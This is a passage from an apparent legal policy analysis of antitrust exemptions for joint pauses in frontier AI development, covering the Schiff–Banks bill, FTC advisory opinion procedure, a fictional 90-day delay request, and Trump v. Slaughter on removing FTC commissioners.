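That could be hard to prove even for honest companies. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a joint pause saves each participant money, and it also removes the fear that a rival will get ahead. A plaintiff's lawyers would search the companies' emails for anyone who had welcomed the savings. If a jury decided that saving money was a substantial part of the purpose, the exemption would fail and the companies could owe treble damages. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could still have filed their complaint if the bill had been law in September.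 The defendants would have had a better answer, but possibly only after handing over their internal records.

The exemption would bind the FTC even though the agency would not receive notices. The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the cybersecurity act. That definition covers both state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones and the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. If the FTC challenged a pause, the companies could raise the same defense they would use against a private customer.

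The government's main remedy would be an injunction. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause if the companies failed to prove their defense, or if the pause was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. On the second ground, the Justice Department could argue that a slowdown by careful American developers would let a more reckless foreign one take the lead. Since this part of the bill covers only injunctions, companies that had acted in good faith would apparently be safe from damages for the months they had already paused.

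The bill limits delay agreements less strictly than its sponsors' description suggests. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) states that the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts. In the bill's text, those prohibitions apply only to sharing information and assistance. The drafters may have left delay agreements out because courts treat a joint cut in output much like price fixing, so applying the prohibitions to a pause could have canceled its exemption. The main limit on a delay agreement is therefore the exclusive-purpose test.

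The bill has many endorsers, including Google, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Gail Slater, now at the think tank American Compass, who called the exemption "well crafted." Nearly all the published endorsements concern Chinese espionage, shared threat information or loss of control over AI. A joint pause appears in none of them, nor in the sponsors' own list of key provisions. The endorsements are good evidence that people across the political spectrum want companies to share warnings, but they do not show that the same people would let companies jointly stop training.

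The bill is a poor way to make the decision accountable under the argument for presidential control, which depends on voters knowing what the president's officials have allowed. The assistant attorney general could read a notice, do nothing and never explain why, and the public might not learn that the pause existed. A president could let a favored company's agreement stand and have the department challenge another's. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, but they would first have to discover the agreement.

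### The attempt to use the defense bill

An earlier draft gave the FTC a role. On June 18, 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an antitrust exemption as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have had companies planning a coordinated delay notify both the attorney general and the FTC, either of which could have sought an injunction.

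Latta's amendment would also have denied the exemption if either of the two agencies determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The FTC's own determination would apparently have been enough to remove the protection, though a court might have reviewed it, whereas the later Senate bill requires the government to persuade a judge. The FTC could not have approved an agreement in advance, but companies would have had good reason to ask for its opinion before they started.

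Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defense bill on July 13, two weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, but it required notice only to the attorney general. The senators' later announcement of their separate bill does not explain why the FTC was dropped, and the timing alone does not show that the Court's decision was the reason. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) reproduces the amendment and records that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table," meaning that senators had not voted on it but could call it up later.

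Both amendments protected companies that exchanged information or assistance in order to coordinate a delay. A court could have read that language to cover the discussions but not the resulting agreement. S. 5105, the July 23 bill, protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements." Schiff and Banks broadened the protection in the ten days between the two Senate texts.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill. The bill attracts such proposals because Congress passes one every year. In mid-November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that the bill was still unfinished and described a fight over a different provision. Until Congress settles the final text, the companies cannot rely on it for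 protection.

### The case for approving nothing

At Georgetown University on September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson commented on the companies' request. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He presented this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Law360 interpreted his remark as questioning the companies' sincerity.

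Ferguson described safety regulations as "barriers to entry" that would protect incumbents from challenge. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for testing and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, so the rules may keep new competitors out. An exemption would then let the incumbents agree to compete less with each other. Ferguson said that the combination of regulation and exemption set off all his alarm bells.

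In October, the administration took up the same theme, calling AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors away from a profitable business. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached federal regulators as well as Congress about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Ferguson's remarks complicate the case for making the FTC the certifier, because they show that its chair deeply distrusts the companies likely to apply. Those companies might expect a refusal whatever evidence they brought, unless the White House wanted a different result.

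The suspicion that companies may be using safety as cover for a cartel is also a reason to have a certifier check their evidence before they stop competing, whereas the Schiff–Banks bill would let them stop first. A certifier could also refuse any agreement that restricted companies outside it. Ferguson's objection is most convincing against a broad exemption combined with costly rules for newcomers, and less so against a temporary pause that binds only the largest developers and leaves smaller ones free to catch up.

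Critics on the left reach a similar conclusion but propose a different remedy. Hanley and Rao consider the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until "real leadership arrives in Washington." Under their approach, rivals can discuss a danger without gaining permission to limit what they produce, whereas the companies' request combines the two.

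Khan wants Congress to regulate the companies directly. She compared the September White House accord, which Trump described as "morally" binding, with the promises social media companies made a decade earlier. She called self-regulation by large technology companies a proven failure, and pointed to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as risky technologies that Congress had learned to regulate. She was criticizing the accord, not an antitrust exemption, but her reasoning applies to both. A certificate that lets companies write their own limits would leave the most important choice to companies that, by her argument, cannot be trusted to police themselves.

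Direct regulation would also ease the antitrust problem, as the speed limits in Amodei's November proposal would, but passing it would take time. An article in Lawfare describes the race between developers as a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off cooperating but each expects to lose by slowing down alone. The article cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every lab to pause, to illustrate how little such appeals achieve. People who oppose both private agreements and a certifier need Congress to act before the danger arrives, and they have no fallback if Congress does not.

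Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies. A few wanted neither. One of them favored regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep their models safe. Another thought an industry body could set safety standards within current antitrust law, but admitted that legal uncertainty might deter some useful cooperation. Only one of the quoted experts was open to an exemption, and wrote that any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to avoid "a slippery slope."

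The survey shows what specialists argue but not how many hold each view. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published seven anonymous replies without a count. It also did not ask who should certify an agreement. An expert who dislikes exemptions in general might still prefer one that a careful certifier controls to one that companies apply to themselves.

Several of the experts distrusted Congress as much as they distrusted the companies. One thought, based on history, that a one-size exemption was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition. Another feared that technology would soon overtake whatever Congress wrote. These are serious objections to a detailed statute such as S. 5105, whose list of covered risks reflects the worries of 2026. They could also support a certifier, because Congress could write a general standard and let an agency apply it to dangers nobody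 had foreseen. But that would give more discretion to officials whom the president can dismiss.

### Why safety is not a defense, and how Congress could make it one

One of the Chamber's experts argued that the agencies may not be allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. In that case, the engineers' code of ethics banned competitive bidding by stopping members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer.

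The Supreme Court refused to weigh the association's safety argument, though it did not deny that low bids could be dangerous. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, because buyers can choose the supplier who offers the best combination. A defendant can argue that an agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition is itself the problem, an argument the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

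AI developers who defend a pause would be making almost the same argument as the engineers, about models instead of buildings. The Court rejected the engineers' argument even though a falling bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. It would therefore help developers little to reply that buyers' choices cannot protect everyone because a dangerous model threatens people who never bought it. It would not help much either to say that AI could do far more damage than a bad bridge, because the Court refused to make exceptions for dangerous products, which it thought would amount to repealing the act.

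The same expert also had a practical worry that once an agency accepts one benefit unrelated to competition as an excuse, other companies will ask it to accept theirs. An official who had approved a slowdown in AI for safety might next hear from manufacturers who wanted to cut output together to protect jobs or the climate.

Congress can still change the rule by amending the statute the Court interpreted or adding an exception to it, since the Constitution does not require rivals to compete. In 2015 Congress created an antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats, and Lawfare suggests that exemption as a model for AI safety. Congress would have to be explicit, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly and would probably resolve doubts in favor of competition.

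Under S. 5105, a court would consider the companies' purpose and whether the pause would increase the danger, but would not balance safety against competition. If the purpose is pure and the danger does not grow, a two-year halt by every leading developer could qualify, even if a two-month halt by one of them would have solved the problem. A statute that created a certifier could require it to refuse any restriction that went further than the danger justified, but this would require the kind of balancing that the Chamber's expert thinks is beyond the antitrust agencies.

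The expert preferred guidance, which might be enough for a shared safety test or a channel for warnings. Guidance would not protect a joint pause, because a customer could still sue and cite *Professional Engineers*.

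## What FTC advisory opinions do and do not protect

AI developers can ask the FTC about a joint delay under existing law. Since 1962 the Commission has had a formal procedure for telling companies, before they act, whether it would object to a plan. *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (Parisi, 2025) explains that the Commission wanted to guide businesses away from illegal practices instead of only suing them once those practices had spread. But the answers bind almost nobody except the FTC, and staff advice does not firmly bind even the FTC.

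### How a request works

Sections 1.1 to 1.4 of *16 CFR Part 1* set out the procedure for FTC advisory opinions. *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition*, which FTC staff wrote for applicants in June 2011, adds practical details, but the commissioners did not formally approve it.

Any person, partnership or corporation may ask the FTC for an advisory opinion on something it proposes to do. The plan must be definite enough for the FTC to evaluate, and the requester must not have started it. Staff do not answer hypothetical questions. If a request describes conduct that has already begun and raises competition concerns, staff will refuse to consider the request and may open an investigation.

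AI developers may already be too late to get an FTC advisory opinion on some of the information they share to detect distillation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that commented on the agencies' plans for new guidelines, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report on this sharing. According to the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum while still unsure how much they could lawfully share. They could ask the FTC about a new program, but not about the exchanges they had already started.

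The Commission will consider answering a request itself if the question is substantial or novel and no clear precedent settles it, or if the subject is of significant public interest. The commissioners then vote on the opinion, according to the FTC's website. Staff can answer other requests. The Commission and its staff answer only "where practicable," so no applicant has a right to an opinion, and the rules set no deadline. According to the FTC guide, most opinions come from staff even when the applicant has asked for one from the Commission.

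The applicant writes to the Commission's Secretary and pays no fee. The letter should state the question, cite the law that raises it, name the companies involved and set out every fact the applicant considers material. Staff commonly ask why the companies want the plan, why they structured it as they did, and whether a less restrictive version would work. Staff also expect applicants to be frank about how much competition the plan would eliminate.

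The FTC ordinarily turns down a request if it or another government agency is investigating the same conduct or has brought a proceeding over it. The pending class action would not trigger this rule by itself, because private customers brought it. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns security incidents, not a joint delay.

The FTC also ordinarily declines requests that would require "extensive investigation, clinical study, testing, or collateral inquiry." Staff do not routinely check what an applicant tells them, and they cannot compel the applicant's rivals or customers to supply information for an advisory opinion. Their guide therefore recommends seeking an opinion when the important market facts are fairly clear and the answer does not depend on the companies' market power.

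A joint pause in AI development is a poor fit for this procedure. To judge it properly, the FTC would need to know how dangerous the models are, how much of the market the participants control, and whether customers could buy from somebody else. Staff might still say whether the pause was illegal per se, which requires less study of the market, but they could easily conclude that it was.

After the applicant receives its answer, the FTC publishes both the answer and the request, including names and details. Applicants can ask the agency to keep trade secrets and other sensitive business information confidential. If staff have already put substantial work into a request, they may refuse to let the applicant withdraw it, and they generally refuse when the applicant's only reason is that it expects an unfavorable answer.

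### What the FTC promises, and to whom

A Commission advisory opinion typically states whether the Commission intends to act against a plan, and a staff opinion states whether staff would recommend action. Neither usually declares the plan lawful. Both depend on the applicant's account of the facts, so an opinion probably no longer applies if the companies later do something materially different from what they described.

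Under section 1.3(b), the Commission promises not to proceed against the requesting party over anything it did in good-faith reliance on a Commission opinion. The party must have presented all the relevant facts fully and accurately, and it must stop promptly if told that the opinion has been withdrawn. The Commission can withdraw an opinion whenever the public interest requires, so the promise covers what a company has already done but not the rest of its plan. Because the promise covers only "the requesting party," a developer that joined an approved delay later would be wise to ask for its own opinion.

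Staff advice comes with no such promise. Section 1.3(c) lets the Commission rescind the advice and, where appropriate, start an enforcement case. Nothing in that section prevents the case from covering what the company did while following the advice, though the Commission might be embarrassed to sue a company for doing what its own staff had said was acceptable.

Neither kind of opinion binds the Justice Department, the states, private plaintiffs or the courts. The staff guide says so and tells applicants not to treat an opinion as immunity. A judge may find the FTC's reasoning persuasive but can reject it.

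The Justice Department's business review letters work much the same way and have the same weakness. In July 2020, the department told Avanci, which licenses many owners' wireless patents together, that its 5G platform was unlikely to harm competition. ICLE notes that the department reached this view partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately.

A Justice Department business review letter is more useful than an FTC opinion in one respect, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But companies cannot simply pick the agency they prefer, because the two agencies decide which of them will handle a request, based on factors such as jurisdiction and familiarity with the industry. The FTC has referred some nonprofits to the Justice Department because it had no jurisdiction over them.

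### How often the FTC has answered

Parisi found 134 published competition opinions on the FTC's website in December 2024, of which 119 concerned health care. The other 15 dated from 1984 to 2013 and covered industries such as money transmission, petroleum and online advertising. The FTC's *Advisory Opinions* database has 387 entries, but it also includes consumer protection opinions. The oldest competition opinion on the website dates from 1982, so Parisi's count misses the procedure's first two decades, when the agency reported receiving many requests.

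Three FTC officials keep a list of the health-care opinions, *Topic and Yearly Indices of Health Care Antitrust Advisory Opinions* (Albert, Monahan and Peay, 2025). It contains 117 opinions, two fewer than Parisi counted, and marks the ones that the Commission itself issued.

| Period | Health-care opinions | Issued by the Commission itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1989 | 31 | 6 |
| 1990–1999 | 54 | 2 |
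| 2000–2009 | 21 | 1 |
| 2010–2019 | 10 | 0 |
| 2020–2025 | 1 | 0 |

The Commission last answered a health-care request itself in May 2004, when Bristol-Myers Squibb asked about a proposed patent settlement with a rival drug maker. Every health-care opinion since then has come from staff, without the good-faith promise. The three most recent, from 2014, 2017 and 2021, all concern a narrow exemption that lets nonprofit institutions buy supplies at a discount. The last one on a joint venture between competitors is from February 2013.

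Health care dominates the record partly because the FTC gave the industry special attention. It set up a health-care division in the 1970s, which now has about 40 lawyers and investigators. In the 1990s, the FTC and the Justice Department published policy statements on collaboration between doctors and hospitals. The FTC also promised to answer most health-care requests within 90 days, and more complicated ones within 120, after receiving all the information it needed. The agencies withdrew the policy statements in 2023.

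AI developers have no comparable division or statements to rely on. According to the FTC guide, a few applicants have received an answer within weeks, but several months is more typical.

When the Affordable Care Act led many hospitals to consider new forms of collaboration, the American Hospital Association (AHA) complained that getting an advisory opinion was burdensome and time-consuming. It added that published opinions gave most of its members little comfort because each depended so heavily on the facts of its case. Parisi suggests that companies outside health care rarely request opinions partly because the Commission limits its own opinions to novel questions or matters of "significant public interest," a phrase it has never defined precisely.

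Some of the opinions resemble what AI developers might want. Albert and colleagues list a 2010 request from drug makers that wanted to share safety audits of their common suppliers. In a 2012 request, generic drug makers proposed pooling sensitive production data about scarce medicines and passing it to the Food and Drug Administration.

In a 2013 case that Parisi describes, a trade association of money transmitters wanted a shared database of agents its members had dropped for breaking the law or their contracts. FTC staff applied the rule of reason and saw little cause to challenge the plan. An outside party would run the database, participation was voluntary, and each company would decide for itself whether to hire an agent on the list.

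An AI incident database with the same features would have a good chance of getting a similar answer, as long as each developer decided alone how to respond to a report. This supports Miller's argument that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. However, that room is for sharing information, and a joint delay raises a different problem.

A 1995 opinion shows how the FTC might respond to that problem. A body that accredits career schools proposed to withdraw accreditation from schools that charged too much, or to make them justify their fees to students, arguing that this would protect students. The FTC compared the first plan to price fixing and, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, refused to accept that competition over tuition was dangerous. It allowed the body only to collect fee information that was already public and pass it on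 to students. Developers who told the FTC that competition was making AI dangerous would be making the kind of argument it rejected then.

### How staff reasoned about TriState's doctors

The FTC's *TriState Health Partners, Inc. Advisory Opinion* (2009) shows how rivals can win approval for an agreement that would normally look like price fixing. TriState was an organization of 212 doctors and one hospital in Hagerstown, Maryland. It wanted to negotiate with health insurers and large employers on behalf of all its members, which meant setting joint prices for the services of competing doctors.

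Staff first considered whether the doctors would really combine their work. The doctors planned to follow shared treatment guidelines. TriState's board had approved 18, and 30 more were in preparation. The doctors would also use common electronic records, refer patients to one another and review one another's performance, with penalties for those who repeatedly fell short. Staff concluded that this could improve care and lower costs, though they knew of no significant body of research proving that such programs worked.

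Staff then asked whether the program needed joint prices. TriState argued that if each doctor negotiated alone, every insurer would have a different group of doctors, which would make referrals and shared records much harder to manage. Staff agreed and treated the price agreement as an ancillary restraint, meaning one that serves a larger joint project and is reasonably necessary to it, so they applied the rule of reason. They also quoted the 2000 collaboration guidelines to explain that competitors do not integrate their work merely by coordinating decisions on price or output, and that savings without integration do not keep an agreement from being illegal per se.

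Market power was the plan's weakest point. TriState's doctors made up 64% of the medical staff at the only hospital in the county. In nine specialties, including neurosurgery and gastroenterology, they were the only doctors with privileges there. FTC staff accepted the plan because insurers could still contract with the doctors individually. They called this option critical and warned that the program could raise serious concerns if the doctors refused in practice to do so.

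On April 13, 2009, FTC staff told TriState they would not recommend a challenge. They had not investigated independently and relied mostly on TriState's account, so they called the opinion "necessarily tentative." They also warned that the plan could become illegal if the promised benefits never arrived. TriState had reported its progress on treatment guidelines the previous July, so the review apparently took at least nine months.

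AI developers could probably meet the first of these tests with a joint program to evaluate models and fix their faults. A bare promise to release nothing for three months would fail it, because it coordinates output without combining any work. If the developers needed the delay to finish their joint evaluations, they could argue that it was ancillary to the program, just as TriState's joint prices were ancillary to its own program.

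They would have more trouble with market power. An insurer that disliked TriState's terms could hire one of its doctors directly, but a customer could not get around a joint delay by buying the delayed model from one participant. The customer would need an equally good model from a developer outside the agreement, and there might not be one if the leading developers had all joined.

### The guidelines that companies no longer have

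A company that does not want to publish its plans can instead rely on general guidance, if the FTC and the Justice Department have issued any. The 2000 collaboration guidelines, for example, included a safety zone under which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration if its participants together held no more than 20% of each market it affected.

The safety zone did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, or that the agencies would challenge without a detailed study of the market. A pause by the leading AI developers would have had trouble qualifying, because their combined market share was probably far above the 20% limit and their agreement would have looked like a restriction on output. The guidelines were more useful to small developers and to companies planning joint research.

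When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they argued that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE replies that the zones never gave anyone immunity and that the agencies only used them to tell companies where they were unlikely to use their resources. That is a good defense of the guidelines, but it also means restoring them would not stop a customer from suing.

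In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said that businesses needed "transparency and predictability from enforcers more than ever." In its comment, ICLE made several specific requests:

- The agencies should restore the 20% safety zone and add one of 25% for joint research, as the European Union has done.
- Companies should have two years to adjust if a successful venture pushes them over the limit.
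- New safe harbors should cover the sharing of AI training data and of information about cyber threats.
- Joint work on safety standards should get favorable treatment under the rule of reason if it is open to everyone on equal terms.

ICLE would keep the exclusion for agreements that are illegal per se. Its proposals would help developers write a common safety test, but would probably not help them agree to delay a model that failed it.

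According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by the summer of 2026, even though the Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. Their replacement for the 2000 guidelines was also still pending.

### An illustrative request for a 90-day delay

The companies and figures in this example are fictional. Three developers sell most of the AI subscriptions in the United States. They believe their next models may be able to carry out AI research with little supervision. They want to hold back for 90 days any model that scores above an agreed level on a test of that ability, while they work together on ways to control it.

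Before requesting an opinion, the companies can discuss how the plan would work, and FTC staff may be willing to read a draft. But the companies cannot yet promise one another to delay releasing models, because the FTC does not give opinions on agreements already in force. Until the FTC answers, each company has to keep deciding for itself when to release its models.

The request names all three companies, defines the models, gives the dates of the delay and describes the joint work. The companies also have to explain why a less restrictive agreement would not be enough. Staff might ask, for example, why each company could not see the shared test results and then decide alone whether to wait.

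The fixed dates matter because the FTC might reject the question as hypothetical if the developers instead asked permission to pause whenever a future model proved dangerous. Yet a standing arrangement of that kind, like the one Felstead describes, would be the most useful in an emergency, when developers could not wait months for an opinion.

Suppose the two agencies agree that the FTC should take the case. The Commission could answer the question because it is novel and clearly of public interest. It could also decline because it would first have to test the models or study the market. If it accepts and takes four months, the review will last longer than the delay. Any one of the three developers could wait on its own during the review, but it would risk losing customers to the other two.

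The Commission then votes three to two in the developers' favor. It tells them that it has no present intention to challenge the delay and publishes the opinion along with their request, and the 90 days begin. If a new majority revokes the opinion on day 30, the developers must promptly stop coordinating, but the Commission cannot take action against them for coordinating during the first 30 days, as it could if the opinion had come from staff.

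A subscriber now files a class action. The plaintiffs in the pending case against Anthropic and others have to infer an agreement from executives' public statements, but this subscriber can attach the developers' request, in which they told the government what they planned to do together. By taking the safest route with the FTC, the developers have therefore supplied the evidence that is usually hardest for a plaintiff to find.

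If a subscriber sues AI developers over a safety agreement, the developers can show the judge the FTC's advisory opinion, but the FTC has no power to end the case. The subscriber's lawyers can cite *Professional Engineers* to argue that safety is no defense for a restraint on competition, and the judge may agree.

Suppose 5 million subscribers each paid $20 a month. A jury finds that the price included a 5% overcharge, or $1 a month, for a whole year. The overcharge outlasted the 90 days because the delay also held up later models that would have forced prices down. The damages are:

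- Total subscriptions: 5 million × $20 × 12 months = $1.2 billion
- Loss to subscribers: 5% of $1.2 billion = $60 million
- Treble damages: 3 × $60 million = $180 million

Each developer could be liable for the full $180 million, and the companies would also owe the subscribers' legal fees. The joint research statute would not reduce the damages to $60 million, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. State attorneys general could sue as well, and the Justice Department could ask a court for an injunction.

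The opinion would have protected the developers only from the FTC, which could have ordered them to stop but could not have collected treble damages. Their best protection against the subscriber's suit might be that the $1 overcharge is hard to prove. The subscriber would need an economist to estimate what a subscription would have cost if the three companies had never agreed to wait, and the jury might not believe the estimate.

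### What a statute would have to add

Australia already has a system that does what an AI certifier would do. Competitors can apply to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission for an authorization, which, unlike an FTC opinion, protects them from legal action over the conduct it covers. The agency can authorize an agreement with a net public benefit. As Parisi explains, it can seek information from third parties as well as the applicants, and it invites comments on a draft decision. It generally has six months to decide, and can take another six if it has already issued a draft and the applicant agrees.

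Congress could build something similar from the FTC's existing procedure, but it would have to change most of it. The new law would have to make certified agreements lawful under federal and state law and let the commissioners weigh safety against lost competition. It would also have to keep protecting companies' past conduct after the FTC withdraws a certificate. Section 1.3(b) now protects that conduct only from action by the Commission. If a certificate protected companies only while it was in force, customers could wait for the FTC to revoke it and then sue over everything the companies had done under it.

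As a certifier, the FTC would also have to conduct tests and extensive inquiries, but its current rules steer it away from requests that need them. Congress would have to make clear that the FTC could use Section 6(b) orders during a review, and would have to give it access to technical experts.

A deadline would help only if it were short. Even the 90 days that the FTC once promised hospitals would be too long for developers who had just discovered a dangerous ability in a model. Congress could let them submit a standing plan in advance, with a defined trigger and a maximum length for each pause. The Commission could approve the plan without time pressure, and the companies could then act on it the day a model met the trigger. This would require ending the present ban on hypothetical questions.

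Customers would need something in return for losing their right to sue, such as a chance to comment on a draft certificate and to challenge the final one in court. The FTC would then have to publish at least the existence and length of a proposed pause before approving it. The commissioners would have to vote on each certificate and give their reasons, since a court could not easily review a short letter from staff.

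An advisory opinion today indicates only whether the FTC itself intends to sue, while a certificate could protect a company from every possible plaintiff. The FTC's decision would therefore be far more valuable to companies, and a president would be more tempted to pressure the commissioners over it.

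## The 2025 removals and the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

A president who wanted to influence an FTC certificate would need some leverage over the commissioners who voted on it. The most obvious leverage is the threat of dismissal, which the law denied to presidents until 2025. The Constitution mentions removal from office only through impeachment, which leaves open whether Congress may limit a president's reasons for dismissing an official. The Supreme Court addressed that question in 1926 and 1935, in two decisions that were hard to reconcile.

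### Myers and Humphrey's Executor

President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking for the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost pay, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so a president has to choose people to help and must be able to dismiss those he can no longer be responsible for.

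Taft's reasoning was broad, but the law in the case was unusual because it gave the Senate a say in dismissals. The FTC's statute instead left the decision to the president and listed the acceptable reasons for dismissal.

The Court considered that kind of law nine years later. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, the commissioner who had championed the FTC's trade practice conferences. Humphrey was a conservative who had called the agency "an instrument of oppression," and Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Roosevelt gave no cause in the dismissal letter. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

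In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice George Sutherland accepted that a president may dismiss "purely executive" officers at will, but held that FTC commissioners were not in that group. He reasoned that the FTC helped Congress when it investigated and reported on an industry, and helped the courts when it advised a judge on remedies in an antitrust case. He described its cases against unfair methods of competition as partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial." Sutherland also wrote that someone who can be removed at another person's will cannot be relied on to stay independent of that person.

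The two decisions were consistent only as long as judges accepted that the FTC used no executive power. Within weeks of the second ruling, the House expressly took advantage of it by adding removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. Congress later modeled dozens of agencies on the FTC.

### How the case reached the Supreme Court

When President Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson chair on the first day. Lina Khan resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do, which left two members from each party. The Senate was already considering a nominee to replace Khan when Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Ballotpedia dates the dismissals to March 18.

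The dismissal letters gave none of the grounds that the statute required. They stated that the commissioners' continued service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities and cited the president's authority under Article II of the Constitution. The courts therefore had no factual dispute about the commissioners' conduct to resolve, and the legality of the dismissals depended on whether the statute was constitutional.

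Slaughter and Bedoya sued the following week. Their complaint, which the *Trump v. Slaughter Joint Appendix* (2025) reproduces, called the dismissals a direct violation of a century of federal law. Bedoya later resigned formally, so the courts decided only Slaughter's claims. Members of at least eight independent agencies brought similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Slaughter's went as follows:

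- In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Slaughter v. Trump* (2025), the judge ruled for Slaughter on July 17. The order told Ferguson and other officials to let Slaughter work until her term ended or the president removed her for a cause in the statute.
- On September 2 a federal appeals panel refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's Executor* had already settled the question. Judge Neomi Rao dissented.
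- Later that month the Supreme Court suspended the order and agreed to hear the case. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's warning in dissent that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence."
- The Court heard argument on December 8, 2025, and ruled for the president on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three.

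### One president and the Decision of 1789

Chief Justice John Roberts began his majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The framers had considered and rejected an executive council, partly because members of a group can blame one another when something goes wrong. Roberts inferred that other executive officers are the president's assistants. If an assistant could use the president's power against the president's wishes, he argued, the country would no longer have a single executive.

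Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the text does not support this inference. She argued that the Constitution already divides control over officials, because Congress creates the offices and the Senate must confirm senior officers. Parliament had also often restricted the English Crown's power to remove officials. Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a single executive, wrote in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace," and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the president's power.

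The text supports a default rule that the president may dismiss executive officers unless Congress provides otherwise. Slaughter's own lawyer accepted that much. Roberts relied mainly on what the First Congress did to show that Congress may not change the default.

In 1789 the House debated a bill to create a department of foreign affairs, which said that its head was "to be removable by the President." Some members thought the Senate had to agree to any removal. Others thought Congress could choose who held the removal power. James Madison and his allies thought the Constitution gave it to the president. They had the phrase deleted because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. They replaced it with a clause that assumed the president already had the power and said who would take charge of the department's papers whenever he removed its head. Lawyers call this the Decision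 of 1789.

Roberts and Sotomayor agreed that the House refused to give the Senate a role in removals. They disagreed about whether it also decided that Congress could not limit a president's reasons for removing an officer. Sotomayor pointed out that no version of the bill raised the issue. Both quoted articles by Saikrishna Prakash. Roberts quoted one in which Prakash and a co-author wrote that the 1789 laws implicitly endorsed a constitutional power of removal, while Sotomayor quoted an earlier one in which Prakash wrote that the First Congress had not endorsed the view that Congress could not modify that power.

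Roberts treated the two questions as one, arguing that if the Constitution gives the president the removal power, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the pardon power. Madison had said much the same in the debate. Sotomayor noted that Madison also saw strong reasons why the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. But Madison proposed giving the comptroller a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President," which supports Roberts's view. Sotomayor still has the better account of what the House voted on, and Madison spoke for only one of its factions.

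The early commissions are also hard to fit into a single rule. In 1790 Congress put a five-member Sinking Fund Commission in charge of managing the national debt, with the vice president and the chief justice among its members. The president could not dismiss either of them from those offices. Roberts thought the president could have removed them from the commission, but Sotomayor replied that there is no evidence any president did. The other three members were cabinet secretaries whom the president could dismiss, so the commission was at most partly independent.

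### Precedent and the FTC's powers

Roberts had a stronger case against the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court had held in 1976 that bringing lawsuits to enforce the law is an executive task, and in 1983 that agencies use executive power when they make rules under a statute. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it conceded that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree." By 2026, neither Slaughter nor the dissenters claimed that the FTC used no executive power.

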